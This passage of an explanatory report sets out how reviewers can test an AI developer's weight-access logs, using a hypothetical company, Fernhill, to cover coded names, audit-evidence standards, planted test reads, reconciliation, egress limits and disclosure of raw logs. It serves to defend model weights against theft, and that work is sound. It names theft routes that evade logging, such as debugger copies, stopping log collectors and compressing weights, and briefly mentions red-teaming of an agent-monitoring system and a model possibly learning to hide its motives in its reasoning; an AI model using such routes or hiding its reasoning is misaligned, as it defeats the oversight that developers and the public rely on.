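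### Coded names and staged disclosure

The simplest way to reduce the conflict is to log access to the weights instead of monitoring staff. Fernhill can record every read of a weight file, wherever it happens, without recording what Dana does in her email or on the web. Most entries will name a program rather than a person, and a reviewer can see those with little risk to anyone's privacy. People may read the files by hand only a few dozen times a day. The records of those reads need protection, and so do job records, which can be traced to the people who submitted the jobs.

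For entries that identify people, Fernhill can replace each name with a code, such as P-41 for Dana, and seal the table that links codes to names. The same code must appear in the storage log, the approvals and the session records, so that a reviewer can follow one person across all three. Two people who do not run the logs, perhaps the data protection officer and a works council member, can jointly hold the table. A plain hash of the name is a poor code, because anyone with a staff list could hash each name and look for a match. Patterns in the entries can also identify people. For example, a reviewer who knows that only one engineer works from Zurich can pick out that engineer's entries.

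Coding the log makes it easier to comply with data protection law, but the law still applies. The entries remain personal data for Fernhill because it can reverse the codes. The EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that coded data need not be personal data for a recipient who cannot reasonably identify anyone. A reviewer without the code table might therefore have fewer duties, but Fernhill must still tell staff in advance that reviewers may receive the log.

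A dishonest company could abuse the codes by assigning a suspicious entry to an innocent person. To prevent this, Fernhill combines each code with its name and a long random number, hashes the combination, and gives the reviewer all the hashes before the review starts. If the reviewer later needs the name behind P-41, the key-holders supply that name and its random number, and the reviewer checks that they produce the original hash. The other names stay hidden. The check proves only that Fernhill has not changed the table of codes and names since handing over the hashes, so the reviewer should receive them before asking any questions.

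Fernhill must also replace names with codes before an entry enters a tamper-evident log, because entries changed afterwards will fail their inclusion proofs. Using codes from the start helps with deletion too. When the law no longer lets Fernhill keep a name, it can destroy the table row that links the name to its code, and the hash chain stays intact.

Fernhill can then disclose the log in stages. The reviewer first receives counts of reads by team and type of account, with a list of reads that match no job or approval. The reviewer then receives the coded entries for the relevant dates, which show whether each person could also change the logging settings. Fernhill discloses names last, for particular entries, after the reviewer gives a written reason. Fernhill should agree these stages, and a deadline for the key-holders to reply, with staff representatives before any incident. If the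 deadline passes without a name, the reviewer should count the read as unexplained.

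## How auditors test records that a company produced itself

When the reviewer asks Fernhill for a list of reads that match no job or approval, somebody at Fernhill writes a query, runs it and sends the result. That person may also be able to read the weights, and the reviewer sees only the list, which can omit reads even if the log is complete. Accountants have the same problem when they audit a company using reports from its own systems. They call these reports "information produced by the entity" and, before relying on them, test whether the entries are right (accuracy) and whether any are missing (completeness).

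Linford & Co's *IUC & IPE Audit Procedures* distinguishes reports made for the auditor from reports that a company uses in its own controls. Both kinds can mislead. If Fernhill's security team reviews a weekly report of unusual reads that omits the research cluster, the team can finish every review on time without ever looking at the cluster.

### The rule for public-company audits

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, requires an auditor who uses information produced by the company to test either the information's accuracy and completeness or the company's controls over them, such as limits on who can change the program that generates the report. The auditor must also judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit. For example, a list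 of daily totals would not be detailed enough to find one improper read.

Testing the controls saves work when a company produces the same report every week. If nobody at Fernhill can change the query without a colleague's review, one careful test supports many later runs. Under PCAOB standards, evidence that the auditor obtains directly is generally more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and asking staff is never enough by itself to show that a control works.

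In June 2024 the PCAOB adopted amendments that cover electronic information a company receives from outside and passes to its auditor, such as a customer's purchase order. They apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The auditor must find out where the information came from and what the company did with it, then test either whether the company modified it or the controls that would prevent this. Cloud logs are a close parallel, because Amazon writes the CloudTrail files but Fernhill stores them. Checking Amazon's signatures would directly test whether Fernhill had modified the files.

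In its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), the PCAOB said it would not fault auditors for skipping that separate test if they see no more than a "remote possibility" that a modification made the information unreliable. Skipping the test is reasonable for a purchase order that agrees with the delivery and the payment. It is harder to justify for a weight log, because the suspect may be the person who administers the storage and because the signature check takes only one command.

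AS 1105 does not bind reviewers of weight logs, and auditors often struggle with it in their own field. According to the PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024), about 17 percent of the comment forms from each of the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles involved too little testing of company data or similar reports. Inspectors use a comment form to first notify a firm of a deficiency, so the percentage is a share of those notices, not of all audits.

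SOC 2 examiners follow different professional standards but apply the same idea. Forvis Mazars' *IPE Readiness in SOC Examinations* (2026) explains that examiners look at how a company generated a report, whether anyone understands its logic and settings, and who can change it. An examiner who cannot verify the data may do more testing, request other evidence or record an exception, even if the control itself works. A common fault is that staff use one report every day and give the auditor a different one.

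### Testing a weight-access report

Suppose Fernhill reports no unexplained reads of its checkpoints in the first half of 2026, based on this invented query:

```
SELECT time, user, file
FROM   storage_reads
WHERE  storage_account = 'checkpoints'
  AND  time BETWEEN '2026-01-01' AND '2026-06-30'
  AND  user_type = 'person'
  AND  authorisation IS NULL
```

The last line keeps only reads with no approval or job number attached. The reviewer would test the report in five steps.

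1. Identify the source system. The table "storage_reads" could hold the provider's original log files, a copy in Fernhill's search tool or a spreadsheet that an analyst assembled. A copy in the search tool lacks whatever the forwarder dropped as noise. BDO's *Understanding and Managing Information Produced by the Entity in Audits* recommends checking where a custom query gets its data and who can reach the data and the query during extraction.

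2. Read the query and its filters. The "person" filter removes every read by "eval-runner", including those by an engineer who logged in as that account. Forvis Mazars' *SOC 2 Readiness for SaaS Starts With Scalable Evidence* (2026) recommends confirming that reports include privileged, service and system accounts. The date filter is wrong too, because many databases take "2026-06-30" to mean midnight at the start of that day and would omit nearly all of 30 June. The last line hides any read that carries an approval number, even an expired one or one that belongs to somebody else.

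3. Watch somebody run the query, or run it again. The PCAOB cautions that observation covers only the moment observed, and that people may work differently when somebody is watching. Running the query independently is better. If Fernhill exports the result to a spreadsheet, the reviewer should compare the number of rows before and after the export.

4. Check the row counts and the date range. The reviewer removes the last two filters and counts everything. At 200,000 entries a day from the serving machines, the 181 days should contain at least 36.2 million. A much smaller total means that entries are missing, and a count for each day shows when.

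5. Confirm that the account running the query could see all the data. Some search tools leave out entries that a user has no permission to see and give no warning. Two people can then run the same query and get different totals. The reviewer can check the account's permissions and compare its total with the central store's own count.

### A correct query that returns nothing

Fernhill fixes the filters, and the reviewer runs the new query from an account with full access. The query searches 36.2 million entries and returns zero rows. The result is correct for the storage account named "checkpoints", but Fernhill keeps weights in three storage accounts, which are separate areas of cloud storage with their own settings and logs. The reviewer learns this from the cloud provider's bill and repeats the search on all three.

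| Storage account | Contents | Reads recorded | Reads with no approval or job |
|---|---|---|---|
| checkpoints | Checkpoints from training | 36,200,000 | 0 |
| eval-copies | Copies for the evaluation team | 212,000 | 3 |
| backups | Weekly backups | 0 | 0 |

The three unexplained reads could cover at most three of a checkpoint's 400 parts, so they may be an engineer's spot check. Fernhill reported none, so it still has to explain them.

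The zero for the backups is not evidence, because nobody turned on data events there. It looks the same in the last column as the zero for "checkpoints", which is based on 36.2 million recorded reads, so a reviewer should ask for the number of entries searched as well as the number found. None of the five steps would have revealed the other two storage accounts, because every step started from a query that Fernhill had already limited to one account.

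### From the log to the approvals, and back

The PCAOB distinguishes the claim that recorded transactions occurred from the claim that the records include every transaction. Auditors test the two claims in opposite directions.

To test whether recorded reads were proper, a reviewer picks entries from the log and looks for the approval or job behind each. An entry with neither needs an explanation. The test is fairly easy because every entry gives the reviewer a time, an account and a file to look up, but it cannot reveal reads that were never logged.

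To test whether anything is missing, the reviewer must start from independent evidence of activity and look for the matching entries. Auditors do this when they suspect that a company has left unpaid bills out of its accounts. The omitted bills won't be on the company's own list, so auditors check which payments made after the year ended were for earlier purchases. At Fernhill, a reviewer could pick 60 jobs that must have loaded the checkpoint and check that each left its 400 read entries.

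Auditors can test a log's completeness only by starting from other evidence, such as job scheduler records, and looking for the matching log entries. This is harder than checking the entries already in the log. The suspect must not have been able to edit the starting evidence, but the engineers who run the job scheduler may also control the logging. Some honest jobs have no entries in the storage log because they reused a copy already on a local disk, so reviewers must investigate many harmless mismatches. The most serious difficulty is that a thief may leave no evidence to start from. Someone who copies weights from a running machine's disk submits no job, and finding perfect entries for 60 honest jobs shows only that the log records honest jobs. Planted test reads and statistical estimates of missing entries can reduce this problem.

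### SOC 2 and ISO 27001 reports as evidence about weights

Developers often cite certifications when they describe their security. One of the few public SOC 2 reports is METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025), an audit of METR itself. METR's management wrote the system description, selected the criteria and stated the controls, and the auditor gave an opinion on them. The audit covered METR's production platform for running evaluations, but not developer sandboxes, non-production accounts or the controls at Amazon, which hosts the platform. Unlike Anthropic's Type 2 report, this Type 1 report covers only the design of the controls on one day, 1 August 2025.

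These choices are normal and METR disclosed them, but a developer that drew the same boundary could leave out its whole research cluster. Excluding the cloud provider can also leave out controls that protect weights. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have audit logging, access approval and protection against insiders, but a SOC 2 report with this exclusion would not test whether they do.

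Published audit scopes mostly describe products. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists ten, including versions of ChatGPT, its developer service and the coding assistant Codex, but has no entry for weight storage or research clusters. Anthropic describes its certifications on a page about commercial products, and *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude* (2026), from the reseller Carahsoft, places Claude in a "SOC 2 Type II–assessed production environment". Controls over those products may well protect the copies of the weights that serve customers. A reviewer needs the full report to find out whether the controls also cover training checkpoints, and Anthropic invites requests for its compliance documents.

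An ISO 27001 certificate can also cover only part of a company. According to Salesforce's *ISO 27001*, the company holds a separate certificate for its messaging service Slack, and certificates last three years, with a lighter audit each year. Each certificate refers to a statement of applicability, which lists the controls the company applies. Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* for Microsoft, for example, covers Azure and other online services "per the statement of applicability version 2024.01". A reviewer who receives only the certificate cannot tell whether the company applies any control to weights.

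Even an audit that covered every checkpoint might not detect a theft, because examiners usually test samples. If 5 percent of approvals are faulty, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including a faulty one, so it is a good test of whether staff follow the approval rule. But if somebody stole the whole checkpoint in 400 requests, and the log recorded them all among 36.2 million legitimate reads, a random sample of 60 entries would have about a 1 in 1,500 chance of including one of the thief's requests. Even then, the examiner might see nothing wrong with it.

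Reviewers of weight logs can avoid this weakness by testing every entry. The PCAOB lists automation as one reason to examine every item, and a program can match every service-account read to a job. At 30 a day, manual reads come to about 5,400 in half a year, few enough for staff to check them all.

Certification also has quality problems. KPMG warns that automated compliance tools may confirm that a control exists without showing that it is effective. An older PCAOB rule let auditors of service companies omit the size of the population they had sampled, so a reader could learn that a sample contained no exceptions without learning what share of the population it covered. The PCAOB's 2024 paper advises auditors who rely on a SOC report to ask three questions that also apply to a weight log: whether the report covers the controls over the particular information they are using, what it excludes,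 and how much time has passed since the end of the period it covers.

### The case for a standard scope

A standard examination is useful because many customers can rely on the same one. A hospital that buys software from 50 suppliers can compare their SOC 2 reports, and each supplier pays for one audit instead of answering each customer's questions. METR's auditor notes that its report serves the "common needs" of a broad range of readers. Management is well placed to set the scope because it knows the systems best. Most customers of an AI company want to know whether their own data is safe, and an examination of its products addresses that concern.

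Comparability is a good reason to use SOC 2 reports, but it doesn't make them good evidence that nobody took the weights, because comparable reports help only with questions that they all cover. A developer could keep the standard report for its customers and also commission a narrow examination of its weight-access records. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, conclude that ordinary IT audit skills transfer well to logging, access controls and weight protection, which makes such audits cheaper than audits of the models themselves. They found little evidence that outside assurance yet covers companies' wider organisational controls or their compliance with their own safety frameworks.

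### Anthropic's sampling-based audits

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to developing plans for auditing its ASL-3 security. It expected the plans to include "a sampling-based audit of the operating effectiveness of the defined controls", attacks by outside experts, and independent checks of its risk assessment. In May 2025 it reported that third-party audits of its initial design had produced important suggestions for improvement. It did not report a completed sampling audit of the new controls.

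The two-party rule for access to weights is well suited to such an audit because an examiner could check whether each sampled request followed every step. A sample from the approval system would include only people who had asked for permission, while a sample from the log of reads could also reveal people who read the weights without asking. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, so the examiner should also ask for the list of exceptions and test every one.

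By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4, which provides for external review of the company's risk reports. Since April, Anthropic has also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company and is separate from management, request these reviews and approve the reviewers. This gives management less control over who reviews the reports. If Anthropic shares the queries behind a claim about access to weights, an outside reviewer could go beyond a sampling audit by testing them.

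## Planted test accesses and comparison with independent records

Rerunning a company's query cannot reveal reads that the log missed. To find those, a reviewer can have someone make test reads and check whether the log recorded them, or compare the log with records that other systems keep for other purposes.

*After the Breach* (2024), a review of research systems for investigating break-ins, found that nearly all of them assume complete logs. But in the reviewers' own experience, some machines had much better monitoring than others, and crucial logs might be missing.

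### How a seeded test works

A seeded event is a known access made to test whether the log records it. Nuclear sites test their perimeter alarms in a similar way. *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023), a draft guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a test in which a person walks through the area a sensor covers and staff confirm that the alarm station received an alarm within a few seconds.

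At Fernhill, a test of the weight-access logs would have five steps.

1. The reviewer picks the routes, machines and times, using random numbers so that nights and weekends are included. The reviewer gives a hash of the plan to a third party, so that nobody can change it later without being caught.

2. Fernhill prepares a decoy, a file of random numbers the same size as one part of a checkpoint. It goes in the same folders as the weights, with the same permissions and encryption. Fernhill must not attach a special alarm to it, as it would to a honeypot, because the test would then measure the alarm instead of the log.

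3. An authorised person outside the logging team reads the decoy by each planned route. A script notes the time, account, machine and number of bytes for each read, and this record never passes through the logging system.

4. The logging team works as usual and knows nothing of the schedule. One senior manager holds a sealed copy, in case an alarm leads somebody to call the police.

5. Fernhill hands over its log for the whole period. Only then does the reviewer reveal the plan and look for each seed. If the order were reversed, somebody could add the missing entries.

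The reviewer counts how many seeds the log recorded, how long each entry took to arrive, and whether it named the right account and file. It is also worth asking for the same entries again shortly before the retention period ends, to check that Fernhill still has them. Invented results might look like this:

| Route | Seeds | Recorded | Right account and file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint bucket | 30 | 30 | 30 |
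| Disk of a serving machine | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Shared disk on the research cluster | 10 | 0 | – |
| Restored backup | 10 | 0 | – |

The log recorded 39 of 60 seeds (65 percent), but that average doesn't describe any of the routes. The log recorded none on two routes because Fernhill had left settings off, which a single seed on each route would have revealed. The one seed missed on a serving machine suggests an occasional fault, such as a crashed collector, which is much harder to find with a few tests.

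### How many seeds are enough

If the log misses a random share *p* of the reads on one route, the chance that it records all *n* planted reads is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 5 percent and *n* is 59, that chance is just under 5 percent. So if all 59 planted reads appear in the log, the reviewer can say with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than 5 percent of reads on that route.

To find the number of seeds for another limit, the reviewer sets (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solves for *n*, which gives

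*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

Quality Digest gives the same formula for factory inspections, where 59 good samples support a claim that at least 95 percent of a product conforms. Because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3/*n*. Process Excellence Network gives a limit of 1 percent for 299 tests without a failure.

| Seeds, all recorded | 3/*n* | Exact 95% upper limit | Unlogged reads a day at that limit, if 200,000 happen |
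|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% | About 52,000 |
| 29 | 10.3% | 9.8% | About 20,000 |
| 59 | 5.08% | 4.95% | About 10,000 |
| 299 | 1.003% | 0.997% | About 2,000 |

The NRC's design goal for perimeter alarms is a 90 percent chance of detection at 95 percent confidence, which 29 tests without a miss would meet. Drug regulators use the 3/*n* rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The rule gives the highest rate that the test cannot rule out, so 59 seeds without a miss are not evidence that 5 percent of reads are missing.

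A single miss noticeably raises the upper limit on the miss rate. For 300 tested items, an auditing table published by McGraw Hill gives a 95 percent upper limit of 1.0 percent with no misses, 1.6 percent with one and 2.1 percent with two. Guidance from HUD OIG (2011), the auditors of the US housing department, allows an exception rate of 5 to 10 percent but bases sample sizes on expecting no exceptions. For weights, the reviewer should find out why a planted access is missing from the log before calculating a rate, because the cause may affect every read on that machine.

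### Choosing routes and keeping the schedule secret

The 3/*n* rule covers only reads like the ones the reviewer planted. If Fernhill's log records all 59 planted reads of its checkpoint bucket, the reviewer still doesn't know whether it would record access through debuggers or crash dumps. The rule also assumes that the planted reads are independent. Fifty-nine reads from one machine in one afternoon all depend on the same collector and settings, so they amount to little more than one test.

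Testing each of the ten routes in Fernhill's coverage table with 59 seeds would take 590 seeds. A reviewer with fewer should use one or two for each combination of route and machine type, because random losses matter less than a route that the log misses entirely, and one seed is enough to find such a route.

Advance warning spoils the test because people fix things before it starts. If Fernhill's logging team learns on Friday that the planted accesses will begin on Monday, it can reconnect ten neglected machines over the weekend. A perfect score would then reflect the state of the log only during the test week, while the claim that nobody took the weights might cover the previous six months. A dishonest manager could also add a logging rule that covers only the decoy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors set their own measures instead of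 checking the ones a company selected, and that they protect the criteria against gaming.

Even a secret test's result can go out of date. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the conditions behind them change. A new cluster or a change to the forwarder's filters could invalidate Fernhill's result the next day. The NRC's draft has a useful schedule to copy, with a simple test at least once every seven days while an alarm is in continuous use, a statistical test at least twice a year, and both after any repair.

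Even a secret test is limited, because the person making the seeded reads does not try to hide them. A thief with administrator rights might stop the log collector before reading the weights. To test that, Fernhill would have to let an authorised attacker tamper with the logging as well.

### Records that arise without the access log

Reconciliation means comparing a log with an independent record of the same activity. Unlike a seeded test, it can cover the months before the reviewer arrived. Fernhill has several such records.

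| Record | What to compare | Who could alter it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler | Jobs that must have loaded a checkpoint, against reads | Cluster engineers, who may also run the logging | Reads outside any job |
| Egress meter | Data that left the network, against approved transfers | The network team | Copies that stay inside; disks that somebody carries out |
| Accelerator bill | Hours charged, against the hours of known jobs | The cloud provider | Copying that needs no accelerator |
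| Badges and approvals | People present or approved, against accounts that read weights | Building security and the approval system's administrators | Remote staff; programs with permanent access |
| Cloud provider's own copy and bill | Requests the provider counted, against requests Fernhill logged | The provider's staff | Reads that never reach the storage service |

The provider's bill is especially useful because Amazon charges for read requests whether or not the customer logs them. If the bill for one day covers 125 million requests and Fernhill's log holds 100 million, about 25 million are missing from the log. In the backup account, whose log is empty, 1,200 billed requests would be enough to copy the 400-part checkpoint three times. The bill does not show who made the requests. It also groups reads with minor operations such as checking a file's size, so a small excess over the log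 is normal.

The accelerator bill can reveal a stolen copy in use on Fernhill's own account. If the provider charges for 10,000 accelerator-hours and known jobs account for 9,900, the remaining 100 could run the whole model on eleven accelerators for about nine hours. Badge records help check who was using an account. If Dana's account read a weight file from a desk in London on a day when her badge wasn't used to enter the building, somebody else may have her credentials. Fernhill must tell staff beforehand that it may use badge data this way.

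*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a simple score, the share of expected events that have at least one validated record. If 60 jobs should each have left 400 read entries and the log holds 23,400 of the 24,000, the score is 97.5 percent. The paper stresses that the score does not prove completeness, because it covers only events that somebody expected. It also requires an independent, versioned rule for what counts as expected, because otherwise Fernhill could raise its score by counting fewer events as expected.

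Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the servers answering customers check each outgoing message against incoming requests and send only those that match. Anyone stealing weights through replies would then need an outside accomplice to send requests, which would give investigators a customer account to examine.

### Egress limits and meters

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave a protected network, and an egress meter counts how much has left. Both rely on the size of the weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network, whatever method they used.

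A thief may have to send less than two terabytes, however. Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary work in which compressing weights to about one bit each looked feasible, if the thief can retrain the model afterwards to recover some of the lost quality. At one bit per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 125 gigabytes.

| Outgoing rate | Full checkpoint, 2 TB | One bit per weight, 125 GB |
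|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 100 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 2.8 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 28 hours |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 200 days | 12.5 days |

A limit that looks comfortable for the full file can therefore leave under two weeks to notice a compressed one.

The meter is a check on the log because it works even when nobody recorded the read. Even a copy taken from a machine's memory has to cross the network boundary. Suppose the meter shows that 3.1 terabytes left Fernhill's research cluster one day, and approved transfers and ordinary results explain 3.0. The unexplained 100 gigabytes are only 5 percent of the full checkpoint but 80 percent of the compressed version. The same gap every day for 20 days would add up to the full two-terabyte checkpoint, so a reviewer needs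 a running total as well as daily figures.

A meter measures only data that crosses the boundary where it sits. If somebody copies a bucket into another customer's account inside the same cloud, the data may never pass Fernhill's meter. A meter also cannot distinguish weights from other data, and on a service that sends customers a terabyte a day, a small theft does not stand out from normal traffic.

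*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed set of controls for the most demanding level of protection, combines a hardware cap on the outgoing rate with staff accounting for the bandwidth used. The cap limits a theft even when all monitoring fails. The standard assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Where it isn't, the developer can move the systems that need the most data inside the protected area or choose other controls. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* describes a way to tighten the cap further. The most capable model would only answer short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full reply outside the boundary.

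In 2025 Anthropic called its egress controls preliminary and experimental. It expected to lower the limits until stealing weights without detection became very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise compromised its systems. To build the controls, the company had to work out how data leaves its systems, and a reviewer would need the same information to decide which outgoing traffic has an explanation.

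### Estimating the reads that neither record shows

When two records cover the same activity, a reviewer can estimate how much of it is missing from both. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population. They mark some animals, release them, and see how many marked ones are in a second catch.

Suppose Fernhill switches on the audit trail on its research cluster. In one week the trail records 80 loads of a checkpoint from the shared disk. A traffic meter on that disk, which was out of action for part of the week, records 60, and 48 loads appear in both. The audit trail therefore caught 48 of the meter's 60 loads, or 80 percent. If it did equally well on the loads that the meter missed, its 80 entries are 80 percent of the total, and the total is about 100. As a formula,

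*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 80 × 60 / 48 = 100

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two lists and *m* is the overlap. The lists contain 92 different loads between them, so about eight appear in neither. With numbers this small, chance alone could move the estimate by about eight in either direction.

The estimate also depends on correct matching. If the two clocks disagree and the reviewer matches only 40 of the 48 shared loads, the formula gives 120, and the log looks less complete than it is.

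A type of access that neither list can record has the opposite effect. Suppose engineers also copied weights 50 times that week by attaching a debugger to a running job. Those copies opened no file and did not use the shared disk, so neither list could have included them.

| | Loads from the shared disk | Copies through a debugger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Audit trail | 80 | 0 | 80 |
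| Traffic meter | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| In both lists | 48 | 0 | 48 |

The formula still gives 100, because none of its three inputs has changed. The audit trail therefore appears to have caught 80 percent of the activity, but it actually caught 53 percent. Milder forms of the problem are common, because every system records a large, ordinary load by a scheduled job more easily than a quiet copy made by hand. The overlap is then too large and the estimated total too small. A reviewer should therefore treat the result as a minimum and choose records that depend on different machines and staff. Test accesses planted through a debugger would expose this particular gap, because the reviewer knows about them without relying on either list.

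### What published tests have found

In July 2025 an employee of the security-training company Pistachio found a fault in Microsoft's audit log by accident, while trying to generate log entries to test a new product. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that Microsoft's Copilot assistant sometimes summarised a file without the log showing that Copilot had opened the file. Further tests showed that a user could cause this deliberately. Microsoft fixed the fault in August but told the employee that it did not plan to notify customers. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), the log did contain an entry for the event, but without the file's name. Either way, a search for that file would have found nothing. Another researcher had reported the fault a year earlier, so for at least that long, any customer could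 have found it by planting a few known accesses and checking the log for them.

In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) ran ten scripted scenarios against a decoy bucket in Amazon's cloud, including refused reads and deletions, and had an AI agent reconstruct each one from CloudTrail records. They checked its reconstructions against the script, so any gap between what happened and what the log captured would be visible. The agent reconstructed nine scenarios completely, and the log events took about 25 seconds to arrive. In the tenth, the script listed the bucket's files, waited twenty minutes and then read one. The agent treated this as two unrelated incidents, although the log recorded both actions. The test was small, they scored it themselves, and it covered a bucket where they had already turned logging on.

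Larger studies of general security tools have found big gaps. *Attack Effect Model based Malicious Behavior Detection* (2025) lists 85 kinds of activity found in reports of real attacks and checks which ones common Linux tools record. Auditd, the standard audit tool, recorded 49 percent, and Auditbeat, a version that the company Elastic adapted for security, recorded 75 percent. Combining several tools raised coverage to 83.5 percent.

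Records can also lose detail after collection. For *Beyond Collection*, Holeman, Hastings and Vaidyan (2026) carried out 50 attacks on vulnerable software and converted the raw records into three standard log formats. Between 57 and 63 percent of the 743 signs of attack survived the conversion. Signs of the attacker's outgoing connection survived least often, at 43 to 50 percent, and the converted logs clearly showed every stage of the attack in only 10 of the 50 cases. Holeman and colleagues counted only the fields that each format requires, so a company that keeps optional fields can preserve more. Their result is still a good reason to look for planted test accesses in the store that analysts search, as well as in the raw files.

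A log feed may be incomplete without any sign of it in the data. SANS's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026) reports this problem in one Microsoft 365 feed, which carries roughly 40 percent of audited activity by default.

None of these percentages applies directly to reads of weights, which are a narrower target than all of an attacker's activity. Still, given these figures, a developer should not assume a miss rate under 1 percent without demonstrating it.

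AI developers have published little that would help, and none appears to have published the results of testing its weight-access logs with planted accesses. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its staff and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found a number of new vulnerabilities. That was a demanding test, but of a system that looks for misbehaving agents, not of weight-access logs. Anthropic has described exercises in which its own staff and outside specialists simulate attacks, without giving the share of attacks that its logs recorded.

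### Risk, cost and trust

Attaching a debugger to a live service can freeze it, and forcing a crash interrupts it. These tests can run on a spare machine with the same settings, provided the reviewer checks that the settings match. Reading a decoy from a bucket or disk carries almost no such risk, so that test can run on production systems. Using random numbers in place of real weights avoids creating another copy of them.

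The main expense is staff time. If planning, making and checking each seed took 15 minutes, 299 seeds would take about 75 hours. Once written, a script can do most of that work, and a first round with one seed on each route might take a day. Reconciliation takes more work at the start, because staff have to explain the mismatches that have innocent causes. After that, a program can remove mismatches with known causes every night and leave a short list for people to examine.

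Keeping staff's trust is harder, because a secret test can feel like a trap. Fernhill can tell all its staff, and any works council, that unannounced tests will take place, while keeping the routes and dates secret. It can report results by system and never use a missed seed to discipline an analyst. Staff will then have less reason to hide faults.

Security analysts raise the more practical objection that frequent tests teach people to dismiss a real theft as another exercise. To prevent this, analysts can treat every alarm as real until the manager with the sealed plan confirms that it was a seed, which the manager does only after they have begun investigating. The manager can also catch a tester who misuses the role. If the plan lists 60 reads and the tester's account made 63, Fernhill has three reads to investigate.

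## Raw logs or the company's own summary

Fernhill had searched only one of the three storage accounts that hold its weights when it reported no unexplained reads of its checkpoints in the first half of 2026. How soon an outside reviewer would discover this depends on how much of the record Fernhill lets the reviewer see. The table lists six forms of access, from narrowest to widest.

| Form of access | What the reviewer can find out | What can stay hidden | Cost to the developer |
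|---|---|---|---|
| Written statement | What the company is willing to assert | Anything it left out or never looked for | Almost none |
| Summary table | Totals by day, account and storage area | Reads in the wrong category; storage missing from the table | Shows how busy its systems are |
| Supervised screen-share | The actual query, its filters and some entries | Whatever the employee at the keyboard doesn't open | The reviewer sees some names and addresses but keeps no copy |
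| Fixed queries run on request | Answers to agreed questions | Anything those questions don't cover | Staff time; the results leave the company |
| Read-only search | Unexpected patterns, which the reviewer can follow up | Entries the reviewer's account cannot see | An outsider sees staff and system details, through a login that a thief could steal |
| Full copy | All of this, with the reviewer's own tools and at any later date | Reads that no system recorded | A second copy of the log to protect |

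A company's written statement can be more useful than it seems if the reviewer insists on exact wording. If the company found unexplained reads of its weights, but none in the account named checkpoints, it could not truthfully write "We found no unexplained reads of our weights." It could write "We found none in the account named checkpoints," which would lead a reviewer to ask about other accounts.

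Follow-up questions also help reviewers check a company's account. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Anthropic's argument that two Claude models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotage. METR listed the assumptions behind its own conclusions and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure might teach a model to hide its motives. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. METR also arranged to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it had completed only one interview by publication.

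Summary tables can contain honest mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer. A Fernhill analyst who entered zero for the unlogged backup account would make the same mistake.

In a screen-share, the reviewer would see that Fernhill's query kept only reads by people, and could ask the analyst to remove that filter and list every storage account. But the reviewer has to think of these requests during the call and cannot repeat the search afterwards. With fixed queries, the reviewer has time to plan and can have each query run on all three accounts, which would reveal the three unexplained reads of the evaluation team's copies.

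Read-only search lets a reviewer find things nobody thought to ask about, such as an unfamiliar account among the largest downloaders. The search tool usually keeps a history of the reviewer's queries, which shows anyone who can read it whom the reviewer suspects. Fernhill should therefore send that history to someone outside the teams under review.

A reviewer with a full copy of the logs can check it against hashes deposited earlier and keep it after Fernhill deletes the original. Six months of entries would fill about 72 gigabytes if each machine read whole files, or 45 terabytes if it read them in eight-megabyte pieces. The copy would still contain nothing about the unlogged backups.

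### How a leaked log would help a thief

Raw logs give a thief much more information than a summary does. A thief can use them to learn which machines and accounts to target and, by sorting the entries by hour, when few people are working. A thief who also has the job scheduler's records can find machines that run jobs but send no log entries, which are the best places to copy weights unnoticed.

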